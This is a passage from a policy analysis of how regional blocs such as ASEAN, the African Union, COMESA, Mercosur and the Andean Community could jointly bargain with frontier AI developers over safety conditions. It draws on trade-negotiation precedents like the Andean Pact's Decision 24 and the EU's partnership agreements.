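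The savings on negotiators matter much more to Brunei or the Seychelles than to Indonesia or Brazil. The model also assumes that bargaining power grows smoothly with each new member, but a threat to a company may achieve nothing until the group reaches the compliance threshold, as with the six states in the earlier example.

### Why members leave

When a condition would improve a model everywhere, governments have a reason to let others bargain for it. Suppose ten states could together get a developer to retrain a model so that it no longer helps people make weapons. The retrained model would protect Peru whether or not Peru took part, but only the participants would risk losing the service or annoying Washington. Economists call a government that stays out and still benefits a *free rider*. If six states are enough, a government's participation changes the outcome only when exactly five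 others take part.

A benefit that only members receive gives them a reason to stay. For example, the developer might switch on a filter only for accounts in member countries, or send incident reports only to members' regulators. Conditions that also benefit non-members cost the developer more, so free riding is worst for the conditions that already need the most states behind them.

A developer can also break up the group. If the threat needs six of the ten states, the developer has to persuade only five to leave. In the earlier example, complying cost the developer $140 million a year. If the remaining five states then gave up, it could spend just under $28 million a year on each state that left, perhaps on a data center or free subscriptions for schools, and still save money. If they blocked it anyway, it would lose $120 million in profit there, so it could afford only $4 million for each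 state that left.

It might not have to offer even that much. A government that expects five others to accept such offers gains nothing by holding out, so it will take a small offer over none. The members can end up rushing to settle even though none of them wanted a rush. To prevent this, they need either assurance that their neighbors are not negotiating privately or a penalty for any that are.

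### How voting rules change what a bloc can win

The members of a united bloc still have to agree on what to ask for. *What Single Voice?* (Meunier, 2000) examines how the EU's voting rules affected its trade talks with the United States. EU members set their common position either unanimously or by *qualified majority*, which then required roughly two-thirds of the weighted votes. The effect of the rule depended on whether the EU wanted the United States to change or the United States wanted the EU to change.

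Unanimity makes the bloc a tough negotiator when outsiders want it to change, because it can concede no more than its most reluctant member will accept. In November 1992, European negotiators agreed in Washington to cut the volume of subsidized farm exports by 21% over six years. France objected and spent the next year reasserting its right to a veto. By December 1993, the United States had accepted softer terms, which let Europe export an extra eight million tons of grain. Most of the other members had opposed reopening the deal, but the bloc as a whole ended up bargaining for the French position.

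When a bloc wants an outsider to change, requiring unanimity weakens it. The outsider needs only one member to veto the demand, and can win that member over with a large purchase or a favor on another subject. Majority voting prevents this, but in Meunier's model the outsider can still refuse, so the bloc gets nothing under either rule. Majority voting adds bargaining power only if the bloc can retaliate. Jupille's *The European Union and International Outcomes* also studies how the move from unanimity to majority voting affected the EU's bargaining, using two environmental negotiations.

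Meunier's case involving retaliation concerns a rule quite similar to an AI access condition. A 1990 European directive gave European suppliers a 3% price advantage in contracts with public utilities, and let utilities reject bids in which less than half the value was European. Europe offered to drop the rule if the United States opened its own public contracts. The United States threatened sanctions and then, in June 1993, publicized a side deal in which Germany agreed not to apply the rule to American telecommunications suppliers.

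Germany had opposed the rule from the start and could have blocked it if unanimity had been required. But the rule needed only a majority, so the other member states carried on, and the European Commission threatened Germany with legal action. The final agreement of April 1994 met several of Europe's original demands, and Europe withheld the telecommunications concessions that the United States had most wanted.

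In aviation, European states negotiated separately with the United States. In the early 1990s Britain, France and Germany resisted American proposals to open transatlantic routes to more competition, but most member states refused to let the European Commission negotiate for them all. The Netherlands had a large airline and almost no domestic routes, so it wanted access to the American market and signed its own agreement in September 1992. Six more small countries planned agreements of their own. In February 1995 the Commission asked them not to sign, arguing that Europe would get a better deal by negotiating together. The Commission received a limited mandate in June 1996, but by then the United States had changed the bargaining conditions in its favor.

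The small countries acted reasonably. They got routes their airlines needed, and much of the harm fell on larger neighbors. Singapore could be in a similar position in ASEAN, since it uses AI far more than most other members and would lose more if access to it were blocked.

A bloc that demands safety commitments would do best to adopt the condition by majority vote, because it is seeking change. Once the condition is law, the company is the side seeking change, and requiring unanimity for repeal would protect the condition. ASEAN and Mercosur both decide by consensus, which would make a condition hard to adopt but could also make it hard for a company or a superpower to undo, provided the members keep applying it.

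### Decision 24: common terms for foreign companies

The Andean Pact is the closest precedent for a pooled access condition. Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru founded it in 1969 to build a common market, and Venezuela joined in 1973. On 31 December 1970, the pact's governing commission adopted *Decision 24* (Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena, 1970), which set common rules on foreign investment and technology licenses. One of its declared aims was to strengthen the members' bargaining position with the companies that supplied capital and technology. Another, according to *U.S. Direct Investment in South America's Andean Common Market* (Staats, 1977), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, was to keep members from outbidding one another for foreign investors.

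A foreign company that wanted to sell across the region at reduced tariffs had to become majority-owned by local investors within 15 years in Chile, Colombia and Peru, or 20 in Bolivia and Ecuador. It could send home profits of at most 14% of its investment a year, and it needed permission to reinvest more than 5% of its capital.

Governments also had to approve every license for foreign technology. They were to refuse any license that tied the buyer to parts from a particular supplier, fixed the resale price, prohibited rival technologies or made the buyer hand over any improvements, and, with few exceptions, any that limited exports. Such limits had been common. Tironi, in *La Decision 24 sobre capitales extranjeros en el Grupo Andino*, cites a study of Chile in which 91% of manufacturers' patent contracts restricted exports.

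Two articles dealt with the danger of separate deals. Article 33 barred members from granting foreign companies more rights than the code allowed. Article 48 committed members to tell one another about the investments and licenses they approved, so that each could seek terms as good as its neighbors'. A rule like Article 48 would have been useful in January 2026, when the Philippines announced what xAI had promised but Malaysia didn't say which safeguards it had accepted.

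The code also used access to the common market as a reward. Tironi stresses that the code did not force companies to sell shares. A company that was content to sell in only one country could remain foreign-owned, but its goods would not qualify for lower tariffs in the others. Control therefore lay largely with the importing countries. Peru, for example, could not give a carmaker it favored low-tariff access to Colombia.

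But the code had many gaps. A member could apply different rules to mining, banking, utilities and the media if it judged that special circumstances existed, and companies that exported at least 80% of their output outside the region did not have to take on local shareholders. Colombia did not apply the code fully until 1973 because of legal problems at home. Staats found that members varied the rules to suit their economic and political philosophies, so investors never got the uniform code the pact had promised.

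#### Chile's exit

The coup of September 1973 brought to power a Chilean government that wanted foreign capital and low tariffs. In 1974 it issued an investment law, Decree Law 600 (Foreign Investment Committee, *Foreign Investment Statute*, 1993), that conflicted with the Andean code. *ANDEAN COMMUNITY* (Gutierrez, 1997) reports that the law removed every limit on taking capital out of the country, and that Chile's partners accused it of unfair competition. Chile also cut its import tariffs to 10%, although the pact was to have a high common tariff. Its partners demanded that it reverse the cut and revise the law, but Chile refused and left the pact on October 30, 1976.

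Tironi thinks outside lobbying played a part. The Council of the Americas, which represented US investors in Latin America, first attacked the code as a whole and looked for allies among local businesses and American politicians. When that failed, he writes, it began to exploit the differences between Chile and the other members. Tironi concedes that nobody had yet studied the lobbying carefully. Chile's new government had its own reasons to leave, so the lobby may have encouraged a break that would have happened anyway.

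The five remaining countries kept the code but relaxed it. Around the time Chile left, Decision 103 let companies send home profits of up to 20% of their investment, up from 14%, and reinvest 7% without permission. Decision 220 replaced the code in May 1987, after 16 years. According to *Foreign Investment* (Esquirol, 1988), this effectively returned control over foreign investment to national legislatures.

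#### What the code achieved

Tironi finds that foreign investment continued under the code, although critics had predicted that investors would stay away. Foreign investment in Colombia rose from an average of $13.1 million a year in 1968–70 to $34.5 million in 1971–73. American companies' net investment in manufacturing across the region, excluding Venezuela, rose from about $14 million a year in the four years before the code took effect to $46 million in the four years after.

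Staats covers a longer period and reports that American direct investment in four of the six countries fell from $4.6 billion in 1965 to $4.2 billion in 1975. The two sets of figures are compatible, because Staats counts every industry, including the oil and mining companies that governments were nationalizing. Tironi's figures for manufacturing come closer to measuring the code's effect, since manufacturers were its main targets. But he doesn't adjust for inflation, which was high, and nobody knows how much companies would have invested without the code. It is safe to say only that strict common terms did not drive manufacturers away. Grosse (1983), in *The Andean Foreign Investment Code's Impact on Multinational Enterprises*, concludes more cautiously that the code had "some significant influence" on what foreign companies did in the region.

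It is harder to tell whether license terms improved because of the code. Colombia had screened technology contracts on its own since 1967, so even a sharp fall in restrictive clauses there would not show what pooling had added. Companies could also comply on paper and recover the money in other ways, such as charging a subsidiary more for parts. The code directed each government to monitor such prices, which takes skilled officials.

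Competition among investors helped the Andean governments because, if an American company refused their terms, they could often negotiate with another investor. Tironi reports that European and Japanese companies accepted the terms more readily than American ones did. According to Staats, investors from outside the United States appeared to have won acceptance in the region because they were willing to enter joint ventures and could offer better financing.

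Many companies invested in Andean countries even though the governments demanded majority local ownership, which most companies would dislike far more than a safety test. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because manufacturers had to comply with the Andean code to get reduced tariffs. An AI developer can serve each country over the internet, so a bloc would have to create a similar privilege. A single approval to serve banks and ministries in every member state might work, because a member that abandoned the common rules could not grant it alone.

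### The Caribbean and Africa in talks with the EU

For decades the EU let most exports from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific enter duty-free without asking for the same in return. The World Trade Organization allowed this exception only until the end of 2007. The EU proposed to replace it with *economic partnership agreements*, under which each region would gradually open its market too.

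Any country that refused would fall back on the EU's ordinary terms for developing countries. The one large exception was the *least developed countries*, a United Nations category for the poorest, which could keep their duty-free access without signing anything. In regions with both kinds of country, some members had a lot to lose if talks failed and others had almost nothing to lose.

The Caribbean had only one least developed country, Haiti. Its fifteen states (most of CARICOM plus the Dominican Republic) negotiated through a joint office and finished in December 2007, after less than four years. Thirteen signed on October 15, 2008. Guyana, whose president had publicly attacked the terms, signed five days later. Haiti signed in December 2009 but did not ratify the agreement for more than a decade.

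The Caribbean states kept their duty-free access. In return, they agreed to remove duties on about 87% of their imports from the EU over 25 years and to open many of their service industries. Schiff counts the agreement among CARICOM's joint negotiations. Bargaining together did not spare the group from the EU's main demand, but it did secure long transition periods, and no member lost its European export market to a neighbor.

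West Africa split according to whether countries were classed as least developed. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana were not, and they stood to lose duty-free access to Europe for products such as processed cocoa, bananas and canned tuna. In December 2007 each accepted its own interim agreement, which opened about 80% of its market over roughly 15 years. Most of their neighbors could export to Europe duty-free anyway and saw no reason to hurry.

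West Africa kept negotiating as a region and got better terms. The joint text that negotiators completed in February 2014 required the region to open 75% of its market over 20 years, and the EU offered €6.5 billion in development support. But Nigeria, the region's largest economy, refused to sign because it wanted to protect its manufacturers. It had little to lose by refusing, since it mainly exported oil, on which Europe charged little or no duty. The regional agreement has never taken effect, and Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana began applying their separate agreements with the EU in 2016.

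Kenya had a similar experience in the East African Community, where it was the only one of the five members at the time that was not a least developed country. When the group missed an October 2014 deadline for a trade agreement with Europe, Kenya's flower growers began paying duties there, while its neighbors' exporters did not. The five reached an agreement that month and Kenya's exports became duty-free again in December, but Tanzania later refused to sign. Kenya eventually made its own agreement, which took effect in July 2024.

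In southern Africa, six countries signed an agreement together in June 2016. Five of them already shared a customs union with a single tariff on outside goods, so separate agreements would have been awkward to run. The other members of the Southern African Development Community had negotiated in different groups or not at all.

These members defected because failure would have hurt some of them badly and others hardly at all, not because they lacked solidarity. The EU's own rules had created much of that difference. Unequal dependence on AI could divide a bloc in the same way. If a developer withdrew its API, Singapore's banks would be affected within minutes, while Laos would lose much less. A developer could widen the gap by continuing to serve hospitals and schools in the poorest members whatever happened. This would look generous, but it would give those governments less reason to support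 the group.

### ASEAN and Mercosur in talks with the EU

The EU and ASEAN began negotiating a trade agreement in 2007 and suspended the talks in March 2009. ASEAN's members ranged from Singapore, which charged almost no tariffs, to countries that still protected much of their industry. They had no common negotiator with the power to settle these differences. European governments also did not want a trade deal with Myanmar's military rulers.

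At the end of 2009 the EU's members authorized talks with individual ASEAN countries. The EU started with Singapore, and that agreement took effect in November 2019. Vietnam's took effect in August 2020, and Indonesia concluded negotiations in September 2025. The EU has also opened talks with Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. The United States has since made bilateral deals in the region as well.

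Once Vietnam's shoes and seafood faced lower tariffs in Europe, exporters in Thailand and Indonesia were at a disadvantage, and their governments had more reason to seek similar deals. Each was then negotiating from a text it had not helped to write. An AI developer could do the same by first offering light safety commitments to the member most eager for investment, then presenting them to the rest as the regional standard.

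Mercosur stayed together through a much longer negotiation. Talks with the EU began in 1999, produced an outline agreement in June 2019 and then stalled, largely over deforestation in the Amazon. The two sides announced a final text on December 6, 2024, and signed it on January 17, 2026.

Under the agreement, Mercosur will remove tariffs on about 91% of its imports from the EU, phasing most of them out over up to 15 years. In the last five years of talks, the EU made staying in the Paris climate agreement an essential condition, while Brazil obtained more time to phase out tariffs on electric cars and more freedom to favor local suppliers in public purchasing. Mercosur also won a procedure for claiming compensation if a later EU measure, such as a rule on deforestation, takes away promised benefits.

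Since 2000, Mercosur's members have had to negotiate tariff preferences with outsiders jointly. Uruguay often objected to this and explored its own trade deal with China, but it stayed in the bloc. China was reluctant to upset Brazil and Argentina, and a separate agreement would also have undermined the common tariff on which the bloc is based.

The EU had more trouble keeping its members united. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against the EU-Mercosur agreement on January 9, 2026, but under majority voting they needed Italy's vote to block it. The Commission had just offered to release about €45 billion of farm funding early, and Italy voted in favor. Few regional blocs could afford an offer of that size. Mercosur's development fund, for example, began with $100 million a year for all its members.

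On January 21 the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's treaties, a process that usually takes well over a year. The Commission went ahead anyway, and both sides have applied the trade provisions provisionally since May 1, 2026. The agreement still needs the Parliament's consent.

### What kept blocs together

The blocs that lasted were held together by shared losses or by their rules, not by unusual friendliness among their members. Most of the Caribbean states faced the same loss on the same date. In Mercosur and southern Africa, a common tariff made separate deals difficult. In Europe, majority voting meant that Germany's side deal on public contracts could not stop the others. ASEAN and West Africa lacked these protections, and some of their members had much better alternatives than others.

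Size mattered less. ASEAN has a far larger economy than the Caribbean but could not agree on a common position, and West Africa's joint terms had no effect without Nigeria. Negotiating as a group did not guarantee good terms. The Caribbean signed as a group but still made most of the concessions the EU had asked for, because none of its members could easily do without the European market.

An AI condition would work best among members that depend on the service to a similar degree, or that agree in advance to help those that would be hurt most if the service were blocked. Members could borrow from Decision 24 by setting a limit on what any of them may concede and telling each other about every offer a company makes. These measures don't require a new regional regulator, but they do depend on governments being honest about private talks.

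### Bargaining with a company instead of a government

Governments negotiating over trade can exchange concessions. The EU wanted to sell more cars and Mercosur wanted to sell more beef, so each could accept losses in one sector in return for gains in the other. A developer facing an access condition gets little in return beyond the sales it already has, so it will judge the condition mainly by its cost unless the bloc offers something new, such as public contracts.

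But a bloc can pass a law for its own market without the developer's agreement and let the company decide whether to comply, as the Andean governments did. The EU could not set Mercosur's tariffs that way. This advantage is greatest when there are several developers. There is only one European Union to sell beef to, whereas a bloc that loses one AI model may be able to buy another.

A company can also split a bloc faster than a government can. The EU took years to negotiate separate agreements with Singapore and Vietnam, and elected representatives had to approve them. An AI developer can offer a ministry free subscriptions in an afternoon and keep the terms confidential. The developer cannot raise tariffs on a country that refuses, but its home government can.

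Trade blocs also negotiate too slowly to bargain over each model. The Caribbean agreement took almost four years to negotiate and Mercosur's took 25, while developers release new frontier models every few months. By the time a bloc agreed on terms for one model, people would have stopped using it. The members would have to agree once on a general condition and then let national regulators, or a common one, apply it to each new model without asking every government again.

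## What each bloc can bind its members to do about AI

A bloc that wants to impose one condition on every new model has to adopt it, make it law in each member state and punish companies that ignore it. The European Union can do all three, since it passed the AI Act by majority vote, the Act applies in all 27 countries without national versions, and the AI Office can investigate developers and order changes. None of the four blocs can do all three, though some smaller groups within or across them come closer.

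### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN's charter makes consensus the basic rule, so any of its eleven governments can block a decision. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste together produce less than 4% of the bloc's output, but each has the same veto as Indonesia. The charter's "ASEAN minus X" formula lets some members go ahead with an economic commitment before the others, but only if all eleven members agree to use it.

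Tech for Good Institute's *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* explains that ASEAN treaties and agreements usually create legal obligations, and that a member that breaks them can face dispute settlement. Guides and declarations do not create legal obligations, although ASEAN expects governments to follow them too. The ASEAN Secretariat cannot inspect or fine companies, and even an agreement binds only governments, which have to apply it to companies through their own laws.

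ASEAN has mostly issued guides on AI. Its digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added a guide to generative AI in January 2025. The second guide covers testing and incident reporting, which a bloc would probably want from a frontier developer, but companies are free to ignore it. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an AI Safety Network, proposed by Malaysia, to share research and expertise. The network could help a smaller member interpret a developer's test results, but it cannot require developers to share them.

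The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu of Singapore Management University calls ASEAN's AI guides a voluntary "normative floor" in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). The guides closely match principles from the OECD and the United Nations. Beyond the guides, Liu compares Vietnam's comprehensive law, Thailand's draft bill, Malaysia's proposed framework and Singapore's practice of governing AI through guidance and existing laws. The four countries agree on principles but differ sharply on which systems to cover, how to classify risk, who enforces the rules and who is liable when something goes wrong.

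Liu doesn't regard this as a failure. Each of the four countries has adapted shared ideas to its own legal tradition and development plans, and none has copied the EU's framework. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also use AI legislation to build up their own industries. Liu therefore thinks ASEAN should aim for national systems that work together, not identical laws.

Differences between ASEAN members' AI rules matter more than their shared principles when they try to set a common condition for market access. If Vietnam classifies a chatbot as high-risk and Thailand does not, the developer faces two sets of duties but no joint threat of exclusion. But members could keep their own laws on liability and risk classes and agree only on which models need a test, what the test covers and what happens if a model fails.

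Liu also points to a harder disagreement. Members are aligning with different outside powers on AI and supply-chain security, and "trustworthy" may come to mean different things to them. One government might trust a model because it passed a test, and another because it came from a country it is aligned with. If a group with those two views blocked an American model, its members could hardly agree on a substitute.

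Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise, writing in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, argues for regional AI governance as a way to create larger and more predictable markets, with less emphasis on constraints. Businesses have good reason to support that, but they would be less enthusiastic about a rule that might remove a model they already use.

### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

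ASEAN's one binding text that covers AI is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which ministers from all eleven members signed in Manila on November 14, 2026. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Its purpose is mainly commercial. Policymakers hope it will help lift the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, roughly twice the level projected on current trends, partly by lowering the cost of complying with different national rules (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push*).

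The negotiations began in September 2023 and took 14 rounds to reach what ASEAN called "substantial conclusion" in October 2025. By then, according to Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade, members had agreed on 73% of the core paragraphs, just above the 70% threshold they had set for announcing it. Agreeing on the rest took until May 2026. That is fairly quick for a trade agreement among eleven governments, but several generations of frontier models came out in the meantime.

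Cepeda reports that DEFA will enter into force 180 days after the signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. Some members may need longer. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement, and the 2019 e-commerce agreement that DEFA replaces took nearly three years to come into force. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) reports that neither the text nor the ratification procedure was public the day after the signing.

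#### AI and data flows

The best available descriptions of the AI provisions therefore predate the final text. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted that they would cover cooperation and shared good practice but impose no binding obligations, since most members had no AI law. EngageMedia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a digital-rights group's tracker, likewise describes an AI chapter that encourages members to follow the voluntary guide. The tracker still lists Timor-Leste as an observer, so it is not very reliable on details, but both accounts describe the AI provisions as non-binding, so DEFA probably doesn't require any member to test a frontier model.

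On data flows, JETRO expected ASEAN to follow the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement between ASEAN and five other Asia-Pacific countries. That agreement lets a government restrict data transfers for any public policy objective it considers legitimate and decide for itself which restrictions are necessary. JETRO predicted that Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand would use such exemptions to keep their rules on storing data locally.

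If JETRO is right, the exemptions would help a member that wanted to suspend a chatbot, because its neighbors would find it hard to argue that the suspension illegally blocked data. But the exemptions would also let each member adopt whatever AI rules it wanted, so the agreement would do little to produce a common rule.

#### Source code

A clause on source code could matter more to regulators than anything in the AI chapter. Some trade agreements bar governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling in their markets. ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, a brief from a Jakarta research institute that advises ASEAN, discusses why governments may still need to see code, for example to oversee algorithms, check products against standards or decide what to buy. Malaysia, for instance, allows access in criminal investigations. The brief finds that recent trade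 agreements have moved from flat bans toward exceptions for regulators.

During the negotiations, civil society groups worried that DEFA would leave too little room for such exceptions. The Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* asked negotiators to preserve governments' ability to audit source code and algorithms in sectors such as finance, energy and transportation. JETRO expected the agreement to protect source code but let governments invoke national security without anyone being able to dispute it.

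Regulators could still test models under a strict clause protecting source code, because an evaluator can measure much of what a model can do through an API, without seeing any code. But the clause could deny ASEAN's regulators the source-code access that the EU's AI Office has. They would need that access if they suspected a developer of giving evaluators a different model from the one it sells. Whether the clause also protects a model's weights would depend on how the agreement defines source code.

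#### Disputes and early movers

ASEAN agreements normally allow one member to bring a case against another. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that such provisions are less common in digital trade agreements, and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership excludes its e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement. Even if DEFA's AI provisions are covered by dispute settlement, members may never use it, since they have preferred to settle disputes privately or take them elsewhere. For example, when the Philippines objected to Thailand's treatment of cigarettes exported from the Philippines, it went to the World Trade Organization. Only governments can be parties, so Malaysia could bring a case against Thailand for failing to carry out a commitment, but not against OpenAI.

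DEFA's most useful feature for a pooled condition may be its flexibility. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready for an initiative, such as data transfers in particular sectors, can start without the others, which can join later. If the agreement allows the same for AI, a few members could adopt a common safety test without first persuading Laos or Myanmar.

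### The African Union and its free-trade area

The African Union can in theory outvote a reluctant member. Its Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly can issue regulations and directives that bind members and impose sanctions on governments that ignore its decisions. In practice, the African Union makes most of its economic rules through treaties, which apply only to countries that ratify them. A regulation ordering 55 governments to block a popular chatbot would break sharply with that practice.

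The African Union's main text on AI is the Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024. It covers 2025 to 2030 and encourages members to write national strategies, train people, improve access to data and computing power, and develop rules suited to African conditions. The strategy doesn't bind governments or impose duties on developers.

The African Continental Free Trade Area, which every African Union member except Eritrea has signed, is more law-based. The Union's Assembly adopted its Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024. The protocol calls for members to develop rules for the safe and responsible use of new technologies, and one annex covers these technologies in more detail. Another annex sets criteria for when a government may require a company to disclose source code in the public interest. These criteria could be more useful to a safety regulator than DEFA,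 since African governments would have agreed in advance on which demands are legitimate.

But the protocol takes effect only after 22 countries ratify it, and in 2025 it was still well short of that number. It also has no agency to apply its rules to companies. Disputes under the free-trade area are between governments, as in ASEAN. A separate competition protocol provides for a continental authority, but members would have to ratify that protocol and then pay for the authority.

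### Africa's regional competition authorities

Some of Africa's smaller economic communities already have regulators that deal with companies directly. The most experienced is the competition commission of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), which has worked from Lilongwe, Malawi, since 2013. COMESA's regulations bind all 21 of its members, which include Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya and together produce about a third of the African Union's economic output.

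The commission reviews mergers, investigates abuses of market power and protects consumers in cross-border cases. It can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover in the region. It has also used its powers against companies based elsewhere, fining the Qatari broadcaster beIN and the Confederation of African Football $300,000 each in a case about broadcasting rights for African football.

West Africa and East Africa have newer authorities. The authority of the Economic Community of West African States, whose members include Nigeria, began reviewing mergers in October 2024, and the East African Community's began in November 2025. South Africa, the continent's largest economy, belongs to none of these three communities.

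Competition law can change how an AI company behaves. In June 2026 the EU ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots free of charge, according to Channels Television's *EU Orders Meta To Open WhatsApp To Rival AI Chatbots For Free* (2026). The EU had opened its investigation only the previous December, and it did not need the AI Act to issue the order. But the order protects rival companies and the customers who want to use them, without making any of the chatbots safer.

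Consumer protection is a better fit. If a developer advertised safeguards that did not work, COMESA's commission could treat the claim as misleading, much as Virginia has done in its lawsuit over Grok. This would help enforce promises that companies have already made, but COMESA's ministers would have to adopt a new regulation to require anything further, such as a test before release.

They could give the job to the existing commission, which would avoid spending years setting up a new agency. The commission would have to hire people who understand AI evaluations, but it already has investigators, rules of procedure and an established relationship with national authorities.

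The size of the fine is a bigger problem. On the middle estimate of OpenAI's revenue from the African Union, about $270 million a year would come from COMESA, so a 10% fine would be at most $27 million. The $40 million-a-year safety test in the earlier example would cost more than the fine for skipping it. COMESA would therefore need national telecommunications regulators to back the commission by threatening to block the service. National agencies can also be much tougher than regional ones. Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following April.

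### Mercosur

Mercosur has only five participating members, but it also requires consensus. Decisions by its main decision-making body, the Common Market Council of foreign and economy ministers, bind the governments but don't automatically become domestic law. Under the Protocol of Ouro Preto, a 1994 treaty that set up Mercosur's institutions, each member that needs to change its own law does so and notifies the secretariat in Montevideo. The rule takes effect in all members at once, 30 days after the secretariat announces that all have done this.

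This protects each member from being the only one to apply a new rule, but it also lets one slow parliament hold up the rest. In 2010, for example, the presidents celebrated a common customs code that has still not taken effect. A condition on AI models could be delayed in the same way.

Mercosur has no binding rules on AI. Its agreement on electronic commerce, signed in 2021, covers matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and where companies store data. A 2019 resolution requires online sellers to give consumers clear information about the seller and the product. A regulator could build on that by asking chatbot providers to state which safety tests their model has passed, but the resolution doesn't require any tests.

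Mercosur's permanent tribunal in Asunción reviews disputes between members. Private companies can complain about a member's conduct through their own government, but the tribunal cannot fine companies. The members' national competition agencies cooperate, but there is no regional one.

The members also disagree about what AI policy is for. Brazil is considering a fairly demanding law, while President Javier Milei of Argentina has promoted his country to AI companies as a place with few rules. Argentina could block a Mercosur condition modeled on Brazil's bill.

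### The Pacific Alliance

The Pacific Alliance has the fewest members and the lightest institutions. A council of foreign and trade ministers makes decisions by consensus, and the presidency rotates among the four countries. The bloc has no permanent secretariat, court or regulator. When members want a binding rule, they negotiate a treaty and each ratifies it.

Their main treaty is the Additional Protocol, a trade agreement signed in February 2014 and in force since May 2016. It immediately removed tariffs on 92% of goods, and it includes a chapter on electronic commerce and a procedure for disputes between governments. The members later added common rules for cosmetics, which made their requirements for manufacturers more alike. They could add an annex on AI in the same way. The alliance has a plan for a regional digital market but no binding instrument on AI.

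Political quarrels have slowed the alliance. In late 2022 and early 2023, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico refused to hand the rotating presidency to Peru because he did not recognize Peru's new government. Chile eventually took over the presidency and passed it to Peru. In November 2025 Peru broke off diplomatic relations with Mexico after the Mexican embassy gave asylum to a former Peruvian prime minister. Officials can still work together during such disputes, but a joint threat to a foreign company would need close and continuing agreement among ministers.

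Two of the members, Colombia and Peru, also belong to a stronger institution, the Andean Community, with Bolivia and Ecuador. The Community is the successor to the Andean Pact, which adopted Decision 24. Its governing commission can adopt many decisions by an absolute majority, which means three of the four votes. These decisions apply directly in every member state, without a national law, and a court in Quito can rule on whether governments comply. The Community's secretariat can also investigate anticompetitive conduct that crosses borders and impose fines.

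The Andean Community's legal system is closer to the EU's than anything in the Pacific Alliance or Mercosur. But its four members have a combined output of only about $0.9 trillion, less than a third of the Pacific Alliance's. The alliance's larger market depends on Mexico, which is not in the Andean Community.

### Comparison with the EU's AI Office

The table includes COMESA and the Andean Community because their powers over companies are stronger than those of the larger blocs.

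| Group | How members decide | Do decisions bind without national legislation? | Main instruments on AI | Regional body that can fine a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Consensus | No | Voluntary guides; DEFA, signed but not yet in force | None |
| African Union | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | In theory, but it mostly uses treaties | Voluntary strategy; digital trade protocol | None |
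| COMESA | By its council of ministers | Yes, for regulations | No binding AI rules | Competition commission |
| Mercosur | Consensus | No, except for internal matters | No binding AI rules | None |
| Pacific Alliance | Consensus | No | No binding AI rules | None |
| Andean Community | Often by absolute majority | Yes | No binding AI rules | Secretariat, for competition cases |
| European Union | Usually by qualified majority | Yes, for regulations | AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office |

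The AI Office differs from all of these in its legal powers and in its job, which is to supervise general-purpose models. COMESA's commission could order a company to stop a misleading practice, but it would first have to learn how to recognize a dangerous model.

A bloc can apply common rules without such an office. Since January 2008, ASEAN members have applied common rules on the ingredients, labeling and safety of cosmetics. A company notifies the authority in each country where it sells a product and keeps a file of safety information for inspectors. National authorities remove products that break the rules. ASEAN members also have an arrangement to accept one another's test reports for electrical equipment. A common AI condition could work similarly, with several governments recognizing one test and national regulators able to suspend the service.

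This precedent calls for caution for two reasons. Members signed the cosmetics agreement in September 2003, more than four years before the rules applied. The industry also wanted common rules, because they replaced different national ones. A frontier developer that faces few binding rules in Southeast Asia today would have less to gain from a common test. It might accept one if the alternative were separate tests in Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia.

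### Which group could act first

ASEAN could issue a common condition soonest by making it voluntary. Its digital ministers meet every year, its guides already cover testing and incident reports, and the Safety Network could help write the details. But companies could ignore a voluntary condition without consequence, so it would give the bloc no leverage until national regulators made it compulsory.

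Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, which will give it a strong influence on the agenda. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to align members' approaches to AI governance and invest in shared governance tools. She gave more attention to helping small businesses use AI. She also said countries should be able to choose their technology partners. They would have fewer to choose from if a regulatory condition drove a developer out. In 2027, ASEAN is therefore most likely to agree on a common set of tests that governments may use, not to threaten to close its market.

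A binding condition is more realistic for a smaller group. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines produce about 58% of ASEAN's output, and all three have the legal power to block a chatbot, as they showed by blocking Grok. Adding Singapore would raise the group's share to about 71%. Adding Thailand and Vietnam as well would raise it to 96%, and only six governments would have to agree instead of eleven.

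On the middle estimate, OpenAI would earn close to $600 million a year in the first three countries. If half of that were profit, the company would have good reason to pay for a $40 million test but not to retrain a model for the whole world, and adding the rest of ASEAN would hardly change that. The group would lose little leverage by leaving out the five smallest economies and could let them join later.

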